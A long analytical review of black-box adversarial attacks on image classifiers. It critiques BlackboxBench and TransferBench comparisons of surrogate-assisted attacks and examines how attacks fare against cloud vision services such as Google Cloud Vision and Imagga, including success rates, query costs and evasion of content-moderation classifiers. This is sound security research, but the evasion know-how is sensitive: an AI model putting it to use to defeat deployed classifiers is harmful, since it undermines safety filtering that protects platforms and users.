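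P-RGF's median of 1 is also odd because the attack, as Cheng and colleagues designed it, first uses ten queries to estimate the length of the target's gradient. BlackboxBench must either start P-RGF from a transferred image, which makes it a different attack from the one in the 2019 paper, or leave out those ten queries, which makes the leaderboard's query count too low.

MCG's median query count also appears to be one too low, as in its original tests, because its BlackboxBench settings turn on surrogate tuning.

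The tuning also carries information from image to image. Zheng and colleagues describe MCG's surrogate as learning from earlier attacks, and the CIFAR-10 test includes up to 10,000 attacks. Square Attack starts afresh on each image. In MCG's original ImageNet test, this learning accounted for only a small part of its reduction in queries. It could help more over a longer run, but BlackboxBench has no published run in which MCG resets after each image.

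The rankings also leave out training done before the attack. MCG and CG-Attack need generators that take hours to train, but BlackboxBench measures only the average and median number of queries and the success rate. Its results therefore can't show whether the queries saved were worth the computing time.

The surrogates' training data also stays fixed, which Zheng and colleagues call the "closed-set scenario". They state this only for their transfer experiments, but they mention no query attack with surrogates trained on different data. The rankings therefore can't show which attack would weaken most if the attacker had only a few thousand photographs from another source.

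Baoyuan Wu, who directs the laboratory behind the benchmark, co-authored both MCG and CG-Attack, and Zheng and colleagues list CG-Attack among their own recent work on the project's website. This doesn't make the results wrong, but researchers usually know how to get the best out of their own attacks. MCG and CG-Attack are also the only surrogate-assisted score-based attacks with leaderboard results for every CIFAR-10 target model. P-RGF, BASES and the Subspace Attack have results only for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50.

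### Averages that leave out the failures

BlackboxBench calculates average and median query counts over successful attempts only. This matters little for most attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 models, because nearly all attempts succeed. But an attack that often fails on defended models can appear to need few queries, since its failed attempts are left out.

ZO-signSGD, a gradient-estimating attack from 2019, shows how average query counts can mislead when they exclude failed attacks. Under the ℓ2 limit, its success rate fell from 99.5% on the ordinary ResNet-50 to 17.2% on the first adversarially trained model. Its average query count also fell, from 596 to 400, because only the easiest images remained in the average. With each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the averages are about 640 and 8,350.

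To compare how hard different targets are to attack, Zheng and colleagues divide the average query count by the success rate. For ZO-signSGD this gives 599 for the ordinary model and 2,327 for the defended one, which is the right order. But the ratio counts a failed attempt as using no more queries than a typical success, when it actually uses all 10,000. It therefore understates the number of queries needed to attack a resistant model, and it can still favour an attack that does well on a few easy images.

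Curves of success rate against query count avoid the problem, and Zheng and colleagues plot them for the ImageNet ResNet-50. Similar curves for the other targets would be more useful than the leaderboard's averages.

### A tie at the smallest perturbation limit

Zheng and colleagues also varied the ℓ∞ limit from 1/255 to 32/255 in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. They write that CG-Attack, BASES, P-RGF and MCG did better than the other methods at every limit, and take this as further proof that surrogates help.

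Their own figures contradict this at the smallest limit, 1/255. They report that no attack there beat MCG's success rate of 0.31, but they give the same rate for Square Attack. So CG-Attack, BASES and P-RGF did no better than Square Attack at that limit, and may have done worse. Rounding could hide a small lead for MCG, but with 1,000 photographs that lead would be fewer than ten images. Parsimonious Attack, which is also surrogate-free, reached 0.27.

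At 32/255, every attack except the gradient-estimator NES reached 1.00, so surrogates could not raise success there either. Any advantage in success rate must lie between these extremes. Surrogates may still have saved queries at both ends, but the success rate at the query cap doesn't measure this, because a success on the 9,000th query counts the same as one on the first.

Zheng and colleagues place the Subspace Attack behind the four winners, in a second group with Square Attack, SignHunter and other surrogate-free attacks that did well. So even in their ImageNet results, having a surrogate was not enough to put an attack in the leading group.

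### What a matched test would need

The most informative comparison on the BlackboxBench leaderboard is between Square Attack alone and Square Attack starting from MCG's output, both for targeted ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Target | Square Attack | MCG with Square Attack | Fewer queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 605 (100%) | 158 (100%) | 74% |
| VGG-19 | 488 (100%) | 143 (100%) | 71% |
| DenseNet-121 | 585 (100%) | 131 (100%) | 78% |
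| Inception-v3 | 844 (94.8%) | 284 (98.3%) | 66% |

Since the final search is the same, nearly all of this reduction in queries must come from MCG's surrogate, its trained generator and what it learned from earlier images. This is strong evidence that a search needs far fewer queries with a good guide, but it doesn't show whether MCG uses a guide better than P-RGF or BASES would. CG-Attack, which also had a trained generator, averaged 629 queries on ResNet-50 in the same setting, slightly more than Square Attack alone.

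The whole ranking has the same limitation. When MCG beats Square Attack, the surrogate may account for most of the advantage, and when MCG beats BASES, the reason may be that the two had different surrogates. A comparison of the algorithms would have to give all five attacks the same surrogates and the same transferred starting image, and reset MCG after each photograph. Square Attack should get that starting image too.

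BlackboxBench's code suits such a test because it lets researchers exchange parts between attacks. Zheng and colleagues used this to combine transfer attacks in 98 pairs. They did not do the same for query attacks, reasoning that research on those focuses on designing a better search within a limited number of queries. Yet starting a query attack from a transferred image is about the simplest combination possible, and it ended ODS-RGF's lead.

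Zheng and colleagues also propose a measure, Adversarial Divergence, that could help researchers choose comparable surrogates. It compares the kinds of change that fool two models. For each model, they train a generator to represent the distribution of changes likely to fool it on a given image. They then draw 100,000 samples from the surrogate's distribution and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to estimate how far it differs from the target's. Across 144 pairs of ImageNet models, pairs with a lower divergence generally had higher transfer success. Architecture was a less reliable guide. For example, attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt and the transformer Swin despite their different designs.

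An experimenter who has both models could use this measure to check that no attack received an unusually helpful surrogate. A real attacker would need many set-up queries to use it, because training the target's generator requires the target's scores for a large number of altered images.

In their 2026 tests of RIBA, Krone and colleagues avoided the matching problem by comparing RIBA only with attacks that had neither surrogates nor prior training. That gives a cleaner comparison of search methods than BlackboxBench's overall ranking. But it doesn't help an attacker who can download a suitable surrogate and wants to know which attack would use it best.

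## TransferBench: testing whether surrogates or queries do the work

An attacker who has downloaded several surrogates can attack their average and ignore the target's scores. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Brau and colleagues, uses this approach as a baseline for eight published attacks that combine a set of surrogates with a small number of queries. The baseline outperformed them. Brau and colleagues conclude that these attacks succeed mostly because of the choice of surrogates, and that adjusting the attack to the target's answers adds little or nothing.

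### What the eight attacks do with an answer

Brau and colleagues split this kind of attack into two problems. The first is solved locally. Given a set of parameters, usually one weight per surrogate, the attacker looks for the image that minimizes the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses. In the second, which they call refinement, the attacker queries the target with that image, uses the answer to choose better parameters, and returns to the first problem.

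BASES follows this scheme most closely. In other attacks, the target's responses affect a direction or a starting point instead of a weight. The table shows five of the eight attacks, with the number of surrogates Brau and colleagues list for the original version of each.

| Attack | Surrogates | How the target's answers guide the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace Attack | 3 | They add part of a surrogate's gradient to a running estimate, or subtract it |
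| SimBA-ODS | 4 | They decide whether to keep a step in a random output-diversified direction |
| Hybrid Batch Attack | 3 | They guide an ordinary query attack that starts from a transferred image |
| GFCS | 4 | They decide whether to keep a step along one surrogate's gradient or try another |
| BASES | 20 | They change the weights of the surrogates |

The other three are newer: GAA and DSA, both from 2024, with four and three surrogates, and DSWEA, from 2025, with ten.

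The simplest baseline, the naive average, gives every surrogate the same weight and never changes it. It therefore builds its first image the same way BASES does. The benchmark also includes transfer methods that use no queries.

TransferBench supplies the surrogates, so no attack can bring a larger pool of its own. To add an attack, a researcher writes a function that receives the target, the surrogates, the images, the norm, the perturbation limit and the query budget. Brau and colleagues also keep query budgets consistent across scenarios, and they record the attack success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

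This may put BASES at a disadvantage, because a larger pool gives its search more weights to adjust, and Cai and colleagues found that its success rate rose with pool size. An equal pool tests how well a method uses the surrogates it gets, rather than how well it performs as its inventors would have set it up. The equal pool is the right test for someone choosing between algorithms, since any of them could have used 20 models.

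### Homogeneous, heterogeneous and robust scenarios

The first scenario uses homogeneous surrogates, which come from the target's architectural family, and the second uses heterogeneous surrogates, which come from other families. The third, which Brau and colleagues label "Robust-Homogeneous", replaces the ordinary target with one trained to resist adversarial images.

The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 17 settings across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the project website's text gives 16. The website also has a summary panel listing six scenarios, probably the three kinds of scenario on each of the two datasets. The proceedings are the version of record, so 17 is the number to cite. The discrepancy does not affect any of the conclusions.

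The same panel lists 15 attacks and 11 target models. If the 15 include all eight published attacks, the other seven are baselines and query-free methods. Eight of the targets are ImageNet classifiers, which leaves three for CIFAR-10.

Attacks transferred well from homogeneous surrogates, but success fell sharply with surrogates from other families. Brau and colleagues infer that similarity between surrogate and target, rather than algorithm design, explains most of the gains in earlier papers. They found robust targets very hard to fool and call attacking them an unsolved problem.

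The abstract, poster and conference slides differ in how strong their claims about refinement are. The abstract reports "little to no benefit", which leaves room for a small gain in some settings. The poster says that refinement never improved on the naive average. The slides say that current methods were worse than the baselines in all scenarios, while the poster makes that claim only for diverse or mismatched surrogates. The abstract's wording is the safest to rely on. Even so, the attacks that adapt to the target's scores did not clearly beat one that doesn't use them, as they should have.

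Tang (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, had already found a similar fall in success. Existing ensemble attacks do well when convolutional surrogates attack a convolutional target, but much worse when the same surrogates attack a vision transformer. Success also drops when the pool mixes the two kinds of network. Tang uses "homogeneous" more loosely than Brau and colleagues, since two convolutional networks can come from quite different families. "Heterogeneous" can also describe either a pool whose members differ from each other, which usually helps the attacker, or a pool whose members differ from the target, which usually hurts.

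### Why a plain average is hard to beat

A simple calculation shows how averaging helps. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has length 1 and a cosine similarity of a with the target's gradient, and that any two surrogates have a similarity of ρ with each other. The average of m such gradients then has a similarity to the target's gradient of

a / √((1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m).

If a and ρ are both 0.1, one surrogate gives 0.10, four give 0.18 and twenty give 0.26. The parts of the gradients specific to each surrogate partly cancel, while the part that the surrogates share with the target remains. If the surrogates resemble each other more than they resemble the target, with ρ at 0.3 and a at 0.05, one surrogate gives 0.05, four give 0.07 and twenty give 0.09. A large pool of similar surrogates therefore helps little against a target from another model family.

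In both examples, equal weights are best because every surrogate is equally similar to the target. Refinement can't improve these weights, and any change it makes in response to a misleading score makes them worse. This may explain much of the result in TransferBench, since the surrogates in a homogeneous pool all approximate the target fairly well, while those in a heterogeneous pool may all approximate it fairly poorly.

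Refinement should help most in a mixed pool, where one surrogate is related to the target and the rest are not. Suppose four surrogates have a mutual similarity of 0.1, and one has a similarity of 0.30 to the target while the other three have 0.05. Equal weights give an average with a similarity of 0.20. The best weights, which rely almost entirely on the related surrogate, give 0.30. An attack that found those weights in a few queries would have an advantage.

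The original BASES tests used a pool of 20 surrogates that mixed related and unrelated models. When the target was DenseNet-121, the pool contained two other DenseNets among many unrelated models. The weight search may therefore have helped more than it would have with a pool drawn entirely from the target's family or entirely from outside it. A test that varied the number of related surrogates in the pool, from none to all, would show whether there is a range in which refining the weights works.

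### Steering and checking

An attacker can use the target's answer to a query to choose the next change to the image, or to check whether the current image already works and stop if it does. Brau and colleagues found that querying the target only to check for success, without updating any weights, worked better than refinement.

Checking can raise the success rate a lot. Suppose an attacker prepares three candidate images from the same photograph, each with a probability of 0.6 of fooling the target, and suppose the three outcomes are independent. Sending one candidate succeeds 60% of the time. Sending them one after another until one works fails only if all three fail, so it succeeds with probability

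1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

The success rate has risen by more than 33 percentage points, although the attacker learned nothing about how to improve the images. A researcher who compared a three-query attack with a single transferred image might credit the whole gain to the attack's refinement method.

Real candidates are far less independent. They start from the same photograph, and some photographs lie much closer to a wrong class than others. They also come from the same surrogates, so they may all fail if they exploit a weakness that the target doesn't share. Successive candidates from one run are often nearly identical, since each is a small step from the last.

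Suppose half the photographs are easy, with a success probability of 0.95 per candidate, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.25. The average is still 0.6. Three candidates succeed on nearly all the easy photographs but on only 58% of the hard ones. That is 79% overall, compared with 93.6% if every photograph had a probability of 0.6. Once the first candidate has failed, the photograph is probably a hard one, and the second candidate has only a 0.29 chance of success. In the extreme case, where 60% of photographs always work and the rest never do, checking more candidates adds nothing.

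Attackers can make their candidates more varied, for instance by using different surrogates for each. The transfer attack of Yang, Zhang and colleagues picks its surrogates at random at every step, so it would produce a different image each time it ran.

Checking also requires less information from the target. The attacker needs only the predicted class, or in an untargeted attack only whether that class is wrong, while an attack guided by small changes in a score needs to see the score. The attacker can also prepare every candidate in advance, without waiting for one answer before making the next image. The naive average therefore beat attacks that assumed more access to the target.

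One of TransferBench's two measures is the average number of queries per success. This average leaves out failures, so it makes checking candidates look worse than it is. It is 1.46 with three independent candidates and exactly 1 with a single candidate. The success rate is therefore the better measure to read first on the leaderboard.

An attack can use queries to check whether an image succeeds or to steer its search. An experiment needs three versions of the same attack to separate these uses. The first sends a single image. The second sends as many images as the budget allows but uses the answers only to check for success. The third also uses the answers to choose what to send next. The second version's improvement over the first measures the effect of checking, and the third's improvement over the second measures the effect of steering.

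### The original BASES figures, read again

Cai and colleagues introduced BASES on the grounds that transfer attacks don't use feedback and so tend to succeed less often than attacks that query. They reported results for the first and third versions but not the second. Against DenseNet-121, the first image BASES made for each photograph, using equal weights, succeeded 75.5% of the time. The full attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, with an average of 1.8 queries per success.

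If each new candidate had an independent 75.5% chance, checking alone would reach 98.5% after three candidates and 99.6% after four. A final success rate of 99.4% is therefore not, by itself, evidence of steering. The average number of queries is slightly more informative. An average of 1.8 means that photographs whose first query failed needed about 3.3 more queries each, so each later query succeeded roughly 30% of the time. Independent retries would have needed only 1.3 more.

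The later candidates did much worse than the first, as one would expect if the remaining photographs were harder. In the invented example with easy and hard photographs, the chance of success fell from 0.6 to 0.29 without any steering. So the published BASES figures are consistent with either a useful weight search or one that only produces more candidates.

Cai and colleagues showed that BASES did far better than Square Attack when both started from the same image. But Square Attack stops using the surrogates at that point, while BASES continues to optimize against them. The comparison lacked a control that keeps optimizing with equal weights and checks the image from time to time. The naive average in TransferBench is that control, which is the best reason to take the new result seriously even though it contradicts several earlier papers.

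### Choosing surrogates

If the pool matters more than the algorithm, attackers should put more effort into choosing the pool. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) measured how much this choice matters. They used 48 ImageNet classifiers, one of them adversarially trained, as both surrogates and targets, with 100 photographs that all 48 classified correctly.

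Instead of fixing a perturbation limit, they measured how large a change each photograph needed. A transfer attack on one surrogate supplied a direction, and they moved the photograph along it until the target made a mistake. They compared the result with two reference attacks on the same target. One had full access to the model, and the other saw only its labels. Their score for a surrogate is

T = (d_label − d_transfer) / (d_label − d_full),

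where each d is the average size of the change the attack needed. A surrogate that works as well as full access scores 1. A score of 0 means that it does no better than the label-only attack, and a negative score means that it does worse.

For most of their analysis, Maho and colleagues tested one surrogate at a time in a heterogeneous setting, excluding surrogates whose architecture resembled the target's. On one target, a small network called CoatLite, an attacker who picked a surrogate at random had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the label-only attack. Across targets, the average score was below zero for all three transfer methods they tried. The best surrogate for each target scored above zero but below 0.5.

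The label-only reference was demanding. For every photograph, Maho and colleagues ran three different label-only attacks with 2,000 queries each and kept the smallest change, for a total of up to 6,000 queries. An attacker limited to a handful of queries could not use this reference, and might do best with a surrogate even if its score were somewhat below zero. The transfer attack also had an advantage, because the experimenters assumed it would stop at exactly the smallest change that worked, which an attacker would in practice need a few queries to find.

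The score also has no lower bound but normally can't go far above 1, so a few very poor surrogates can pull the average down a long way. But Maho and colleagues found more negative than positive scores among all pairs of models, which means the poor average doesn't come only from a few extreme cases.

The label-only attack's changes were also large by the standards of most query attacks. To fool CoatLite on half the photographs, it needed an average change of 9.7 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, while the attack with full access needed 0.19. For an image with 150,000 values scaled between 0 and 1, a change of 9.7 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 15, compared with the limit of 3 in BlackboxBench.

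Similar architectures usually transferred better, as in TransferBench, but there were exceptions. EfficientNet-B0 was a better surrogate for the large MixNet than the medium MixNet was. Attacks from the transformer ConViT worked exceptionally well on Twins, which has a very different design. Some models were good or bad surrogates for almost every target. PiT-small always transferred well, and DPN68b always transferred poorly. Sorting pools by family, as TransferBench does, therefore controls similarity only roughly, and two heterogeneous pools could differ a great deal in how much they help.

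Typically one surrogate stood out for a given target, but another would have been better for about 40% of photographs. An attacker who knew the best surrogate for each photograph would score close to 0.5, which is not much higher than the score for the best single surrogate. No method that chooses one surrogate per photograph can beat that score. If weights behave similarly, refinement can add only a little once the attacker has found a good surrogate, and the first few queries would have to identify that surrogate.

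Maho and colleagues propose spending queries on a different task. Their method, FiT, ranks surrogates by

FiT(s, t, x) = ModSim(s, t) × TransQ(s, x),

where s is the surrogate, t the target and x the photograph. The first factor measures how similar the two models are, and the second measures the quality of the adversarial image that the surrogate produces. Only the first involves the target. The attacker can thus estimate it once, with a few set-up queries, and reuse it for every photograph. They report that FiT is very good at finding the best surrogate.

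The negative result for refinement in TransferBench does not count against using queries to choose a surrogate. It concerns attacks that adjust themselves separately for each photograph, where each adjustment must make up for the queries it uses within a few queries, whereas a choice of surrogate lasts for the whole attack.

Benchmarks for pure transfer attacks face the same difficulty. Li et al. (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, complain of unfair comparisons and too little attention to the range of possible surrogates and targets. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, tests more than 30 methods on ten ImageNet models, and they use it to give advice on choosing models as well as methods. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, find that the field still has no standard framework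 or criteria for evaluating transfer attacks, and that published assessments may be biased as a result. Researchers can therefore choose surrogates that favour a new method without breaking any agreed rule.

### Two benchmarks with apparently opposite results

In BlackboxBench, which let attacks make thousands of queries per image, surrogate-assisted attacks ranked first with score feedback and with label feedback. Zheng and colleagues saw this as progress in the design of query attacks. But Brau and colleagues found that broadly similar attacks could not beat a plain average of their surrogates.

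The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Zheng and colleagues ranked attacks that all query the target, some with surrogates and some without, so their ranking measures the benefit of adding surrogates. Brau and colleagues gave every attack surrogates and varied how it used the target's responses, to measure what the queries contribute. They also tested the claim that a few queries are enough, whereas an attack in BlackboxBench can keep searching long after its surrogates stop helping.

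Only BASES and the Subspace Attack appear in both benchmarks. On ImageNet, BASES was in the leading group in BlackboxBench, ahead of the surrogate-free attacks, but in TransferBench it was behind the naive average. Both rankings would follow if BASES got its advantage from the surrogates and the weight search contributed little. BlackboxBench could not have revealed this, because it ranks transfer attacks separately from query attacks. It never compared MCG with the winners of its transfer category, SIA for untargeted attacks and the Bayesian Attack for targeted ones, when those winners were also allowed a few checks.

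The published numbers support the idea that the query cap matters. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 in BlackboxBench, P-RGF fooled every image with a median of one query and an average of 244. At least half the images therefore took one query, and the rest averaged about 487 or more. A cap of 50 queries would have cut off most of the search that took P-RGF to 100% success, leaving it much like a transfer attack that checks whether each image fooled the model.

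*Hybrid Batch Attacks* is an even clearer example. In its targeted attacks on ImageNet, transferred images rarely succeeded, and almost all the success came from queries. This attack is one of the eight in TransferBench, where it did not beat the baselines. TransferBench therefore gives no reason to think that queries are useless to an attacker who has surrogates and plenty of time.

The kind of search may matter as much as its length. BASES and the Subspace Attack can move only in directions that their surrogates supply, whereas P-RGF can fall back on random directions and MCG switches to an attack such as Square Attack. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, BASES and the Subspace Attack had the highest averages of the five surrogate-assisted attacks, as expected if feedback helps mainly by leading the attack beyond what the surrogates suggest. The evidence is weak because the five attacks may have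 had unequal surrogates and because BASES did much better on ImageNet.

Targeted attacks fit this pattern less well. In the original BASES tests, when the first image failed, continuing to use the surrogates worked far better than switching to Square Attack, whether or not the weights needed to change.

Robust targets are another exception to the idea that surrogates, rather than queries, account for an attack's success. Djilani and colleagues found that Square Attack, which had a larger query budget but no surrogates, did better than BASES against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They argue that conclusions from earlier benchmarks, which mostly used weak defences, do not carry over to such models. TransferBench's robust scenario calls for the same caution, because its website mentions robust models only as targets, and Djilani and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates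 can make BASES considerably more successful against them. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from differences in how the surrogates and targets were trained, rather than from the attacks.

TransferBench also doesn't test MCG, the winner of the other benchmark, among its eight attacks. A simple baseline for comparison would be Hybrid-Square, with its first image generated from the averaged surrogates. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, Square Attack averages 217 queries with each failure counted as 10,000, and MCG averages 38. If the first image succeeded on a share t of photographs and the rest were no harder than usual, Hybrid-Square would average 1 + (1 − t) × 217 queries, matching MCG at a t of about 83%. The remaining photographs would probably be harder, so the threshold is likely to be higher. Such a transfer rate is plausible with homogeneous surrogates but may be unachievable with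 surrogates from other families.

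## Attacks on cloud services compared with attacks on local copies

Most of the targets in these comparisons ran on the researchers' own computers, where an attack could pass pixel values directly to the classifier. An attack on a commercial service must instead upload an image file, which the service decodes and resizes before classifying it. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) argue that experiments that skip these steps make attacks look more effective than they are.

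### Three assumptions about the input

Wu and colleagues criticise six earlier papers, including those that introduced SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack, because their attacks change the image after resizing it for the classifier. This assumes that the attacker knows the classifier's input size, which a service doesn't have to reveal. Resizing also reduces the number of values the attack has to search. A photograph of 500 × 375 pixels has 562,500 colour values, but only 150,528 at 224 × 224.

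Local experiments also tend to skip JPEG encoding. Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, a commercial image-tagging service, accept JPEG files. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include part of the adversarial change. Image files also normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so rounding can erase very small changes. An attack that skips the encoding in effect bypasses the service's decoder and sends its input directly to the classifier.

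Bandits makes a third assumption, that the classifier will score images whose pixel values are outside the valid range. It doesn't keep values within that range while it estimates gradients, so it may try a value of 260, which an ordinary image file can't hold. A service would reject that image, but a local classifier returns a score, which the attack uses.

Resizing may matter little for a transfer attack. When Li et al. restored the targets' usual resizing and cropping, average accuracy on the same adversarial images rose only from 86.16% to 87.79%. Resizing could weaken query-based attacks more, because a distorted output also affects the choice of the next query.

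### The test on a simulated service

Wu and colleagues timed queries to Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, but they ran their attacks against DeepAPI, a service they built. DeepAPI passes uploaded images to VGG-16, ResNet-50 or Inception-v3. The test therefore shows how a realistic input process affects attacks on familiar models, not how well commercial models resist them.

The photographs came from a set of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and ε was 0.05. SimBA's success rate was about 5%. Wu and colleagues report that Square Attack succeeded less often and needed more queries on DeepAPI than on local models, and that Bandits' success rate was significantly lower. They measured total attack time on only 100 of the photographs, which took 120 hours, and estimate that all 1,000 could have taken over 50 days.

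The design of Bandits helps to explain its large loss. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) proved that the best existing gradient estimators were essentially optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Reducing the number of queries further therefore required prior information, and they found two kinds that need no surrogate. Gradients at successive steps typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so Bandits carries its estimate over from one step to the next. Gradients at neighbouring pixels are also similar, so Bandits can test changes that are uniform across small square tiles.

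They tested both ideas on a local Inception-v3 under an ℓ∞ limit, with a cap of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Queries per success | Queries on images NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with no prior information | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, successive steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, successive steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Both kinds of information become less reliable on a full-size photograph. Wu and colleagues explain that bilinear resizing, which computes each new pixel from a few nearby original ones, skips many pixels of a high-resolution image. The gradient at a skipped pixel is zero, even if its neighbour's is large. Bandits carries its estimate from one step to the next, so errors in one step probably affect later ones.

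Encoding may have added to the loss. If a gradient estimator's test step had an ℓ2 length of 0.1 and were spread evenly over Inception-v3's 268,203 input values, it would change each by about 0.0002. Neighbouring whole-number values are 0.004 apart, so rounding would erase or badly distort the step. Square Attack changes each value by the full ε, about 13 whole-number steps here, so rounding should affect it much less.

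The comparison can't separate these causes because attacks on DeepAPI appear to have faced resizing, encoding and the valid pixel range together. Resizing alone should hurt the tiled version of Bandits less, because that version adds the same amount to every pixel in a tile, including the ones that resizing uses. An attacker who doesn't need a high-resolution result could also shrink the photograph before uploading it, which would restore much of the advantage of a local test.

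### Surrogate-guided attacks on real services

Wu and colleagues tested no attack that uses surrogate gradients, so applying their results to such attacks is an inference. P-RGF measures the effect of small changes to the image, so rounding and compression would probably hurt it much as they hurt Bandits. BASES sends finished adversarial images and should be hurt less, like the transfer attack that Li et al. tested. If the attacker guesses the wrong input size, the surrogate's gradient will probably also match the target's less well.

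*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* provides a little direct evidence from the cloud service Imagga. It tested attacks on 20 ImageNet photographs, with at most 500 queries per photograph. An attack succeeded if it removed the service's original top three labels. Imagga's model recognises over 3,000 types of everyday object, and its training data is unknown.

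| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | No | 70% | 155 | 96 |
| Subspace Attack | Yes | 55% | 274 | 215 |
| SignHunter | No | 50% | 128 | 71 |
| Bandits | No | 50% | 178 | 127 |
| NES | No | 30% | 373 | 361 |

In Yan and colleagues' local untargeted tests, the Subspace Attack needed 33% to 57% fewer queries than Bandits, its surrogate-free counterpart. Against Imagga, the Subspace Attack succeeded on 11 of 20 photographs and Bandits on 10, but the Subspace Attack used over 50% more queries on average. Twenty photographs are too few to show that the surrogates did harm, but the usual large reduction in queries did not appear. CG-Attack, whose generator had learned from four surrogates, did better than every other attack in the table, so surrogates may still help against a real service.

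SimBA succeeded on 70% of photographs in this test and about 5% in the DeepAPI test. The two tests defined success differently and may have used different perturbation limits, so neither figure is a good estimate for cloud services in general.

Papernot and colleagues attacked MetaMind in 2016, before Wu and colleagues published what they call the first study of online black-box attacks on cloud services. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) also described a surrogate-guided attack that fooled Google Cloud Vision in about 400 queries, as a proof of concept.

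### Money and waiting time

Wu and colleagues put the price of a cloud service at $1 per 1,000 requests. At that price, attacking 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each costs about $1,000. An attacker with one image would pay about $1.

The wait is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who queries a cloud service. A cloud service typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer, while a local model on a graphics card can answer over 100 queries per second. At 1,000 queries per image, attacking one image through the cloud service takes 8 to 33 minutes, and attacking a thousand images one after another takes 6 to 23 days.

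Sending several queries at once shortens the wait, but by very different amounts.

| Service | Time for a single query | Average per query, 20 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 0.45 s | 0.06 s |
| Imagga | 1.69 s | 1.10 s |
| DeepAPI | 0.54 s | 0.08 s |

Attacking many images at once on DeepAPI cut the total time to about a fifth, which Wu and colleagues credit to load balancing, where several machines share a service's work. Imagga gained little, taking 22 seconds to answer 20 simultaneous queries. Getting answers faster does not lower the price.

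Some attacks can make better use of simultaneous queries than others. P-RGF could test its 50 directions at the same time, because no test depends on the result of another. Square Attack normally checks whether one square helped before it tries the next, although Wu and colleagues built a version that tries several at once. Two attacks with equal query counts can therefore take very different amounts of time.

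The time each query takes also affects the value of using many surrogates. In the targeted tests on VGG-19, BASES averaged 3 queries and GFCS 101, but BASES needed 54 seconds of local computation. If each query takes half a second, BASES finishes in about 56 seconds and GFCS in about 51, not counting GFCS's much shorter local computation. If each query takes two seconds, BASES finishes in 60 seconds and GFCS in more than three minutes.

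### Which surrogate choices helped against commercial services

A simulated service like DeepAPI can't reproduce a commercial model's private architecture, training data and labels. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested advice about surrogates from laboratory studies on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition and the services of Alibaba and Baidu. They used 180 combinations of surrogate, surrogate training and attack, each with 200 photographs. These were pure transfer attacks, so the results show how well the surrogate guided the attack, not how well queries could correct that guidance.

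Success was difficult to define because a service can return several acceptable labels for one image. For a photo of a baseball, Amazon's Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each object by hand and ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which they set at 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. An untargeted attack succeeded if no acceptable label remained. Averaged over all settings with ResNet surrogates, untargeted attacks succeeded on 23% of images at Google, 19% at Baidu, 7% at Amazon and 6% at Alibaba. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures.

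Several laboratory findings did not hold for the object-recognition services.

| Choice | Earlier laboratory finding | Result on commercial services |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Simpler surrogates transfer better | Three depths of ResNet did about equally well; VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs |
| Architecture | VGG surrogates transfer well, others rarely outside their own family | No family was clearly best |
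| Attack | Single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | The same, with a lead of seven percentage points for the single-step FGSM over the iterative PGD |

Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were about 5% more accurate, but untargeted attacks with them succeeded 1.8 points less often and targeted attacks 2.0 points more often. If pretraining simply made a surrogate more like the target, both rates should have risen. In gender recognition, pretraining helped both types of attack, and the shallowest ResNet worked best.

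The choice of surrogate mattered very little overall. In Mao and colleagues' statistical model of untargeted attacks on object recognition, differences between services explained 64.5% of the variation in success rates, and the attack algorithm explained another 24.3 percentage points. Pretraining the surrogate and changing its training data together explained 1.1 points, and its depth explained no measurable share.

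Brau and colleagues, by contrast, found in TransferBench that the choice of surrogates was decisive. The range of surrogates may explain the difference. Mao and colleagues used one convolutional network at a time, trained or fine-tuned on about 400 images from each of ten classes, so all their surrogates may have been similarly poor. Surrogates from the same family as the target gave the best results in TransferBench, but an attacker can't deliberately choose these when a service keeps its architecture secret.

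In another test, Mao and colleagues used no gradients. They moved every colour value up or down at random by a tenth of its range and repeated this until the result fooled the surrogate. The noise fooled Google on 39.1% of images, Baidu on 36.7%, Alibaba on 25.4% and Amazon on 16.5%, well above the averages for the other attacks. The comparison favours the noise, because it changed every value by the full amount while some of the other attacks search for the smallest change that works. Still, a surrogate-guided attack on a commercial service should at least beat noise of the same size.

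### Queries that raise an alarm

A social network might use a classifier to find banned pictures and suspend the accounts that upload them. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a banned class. They define an attack's cost as

Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c_0 is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

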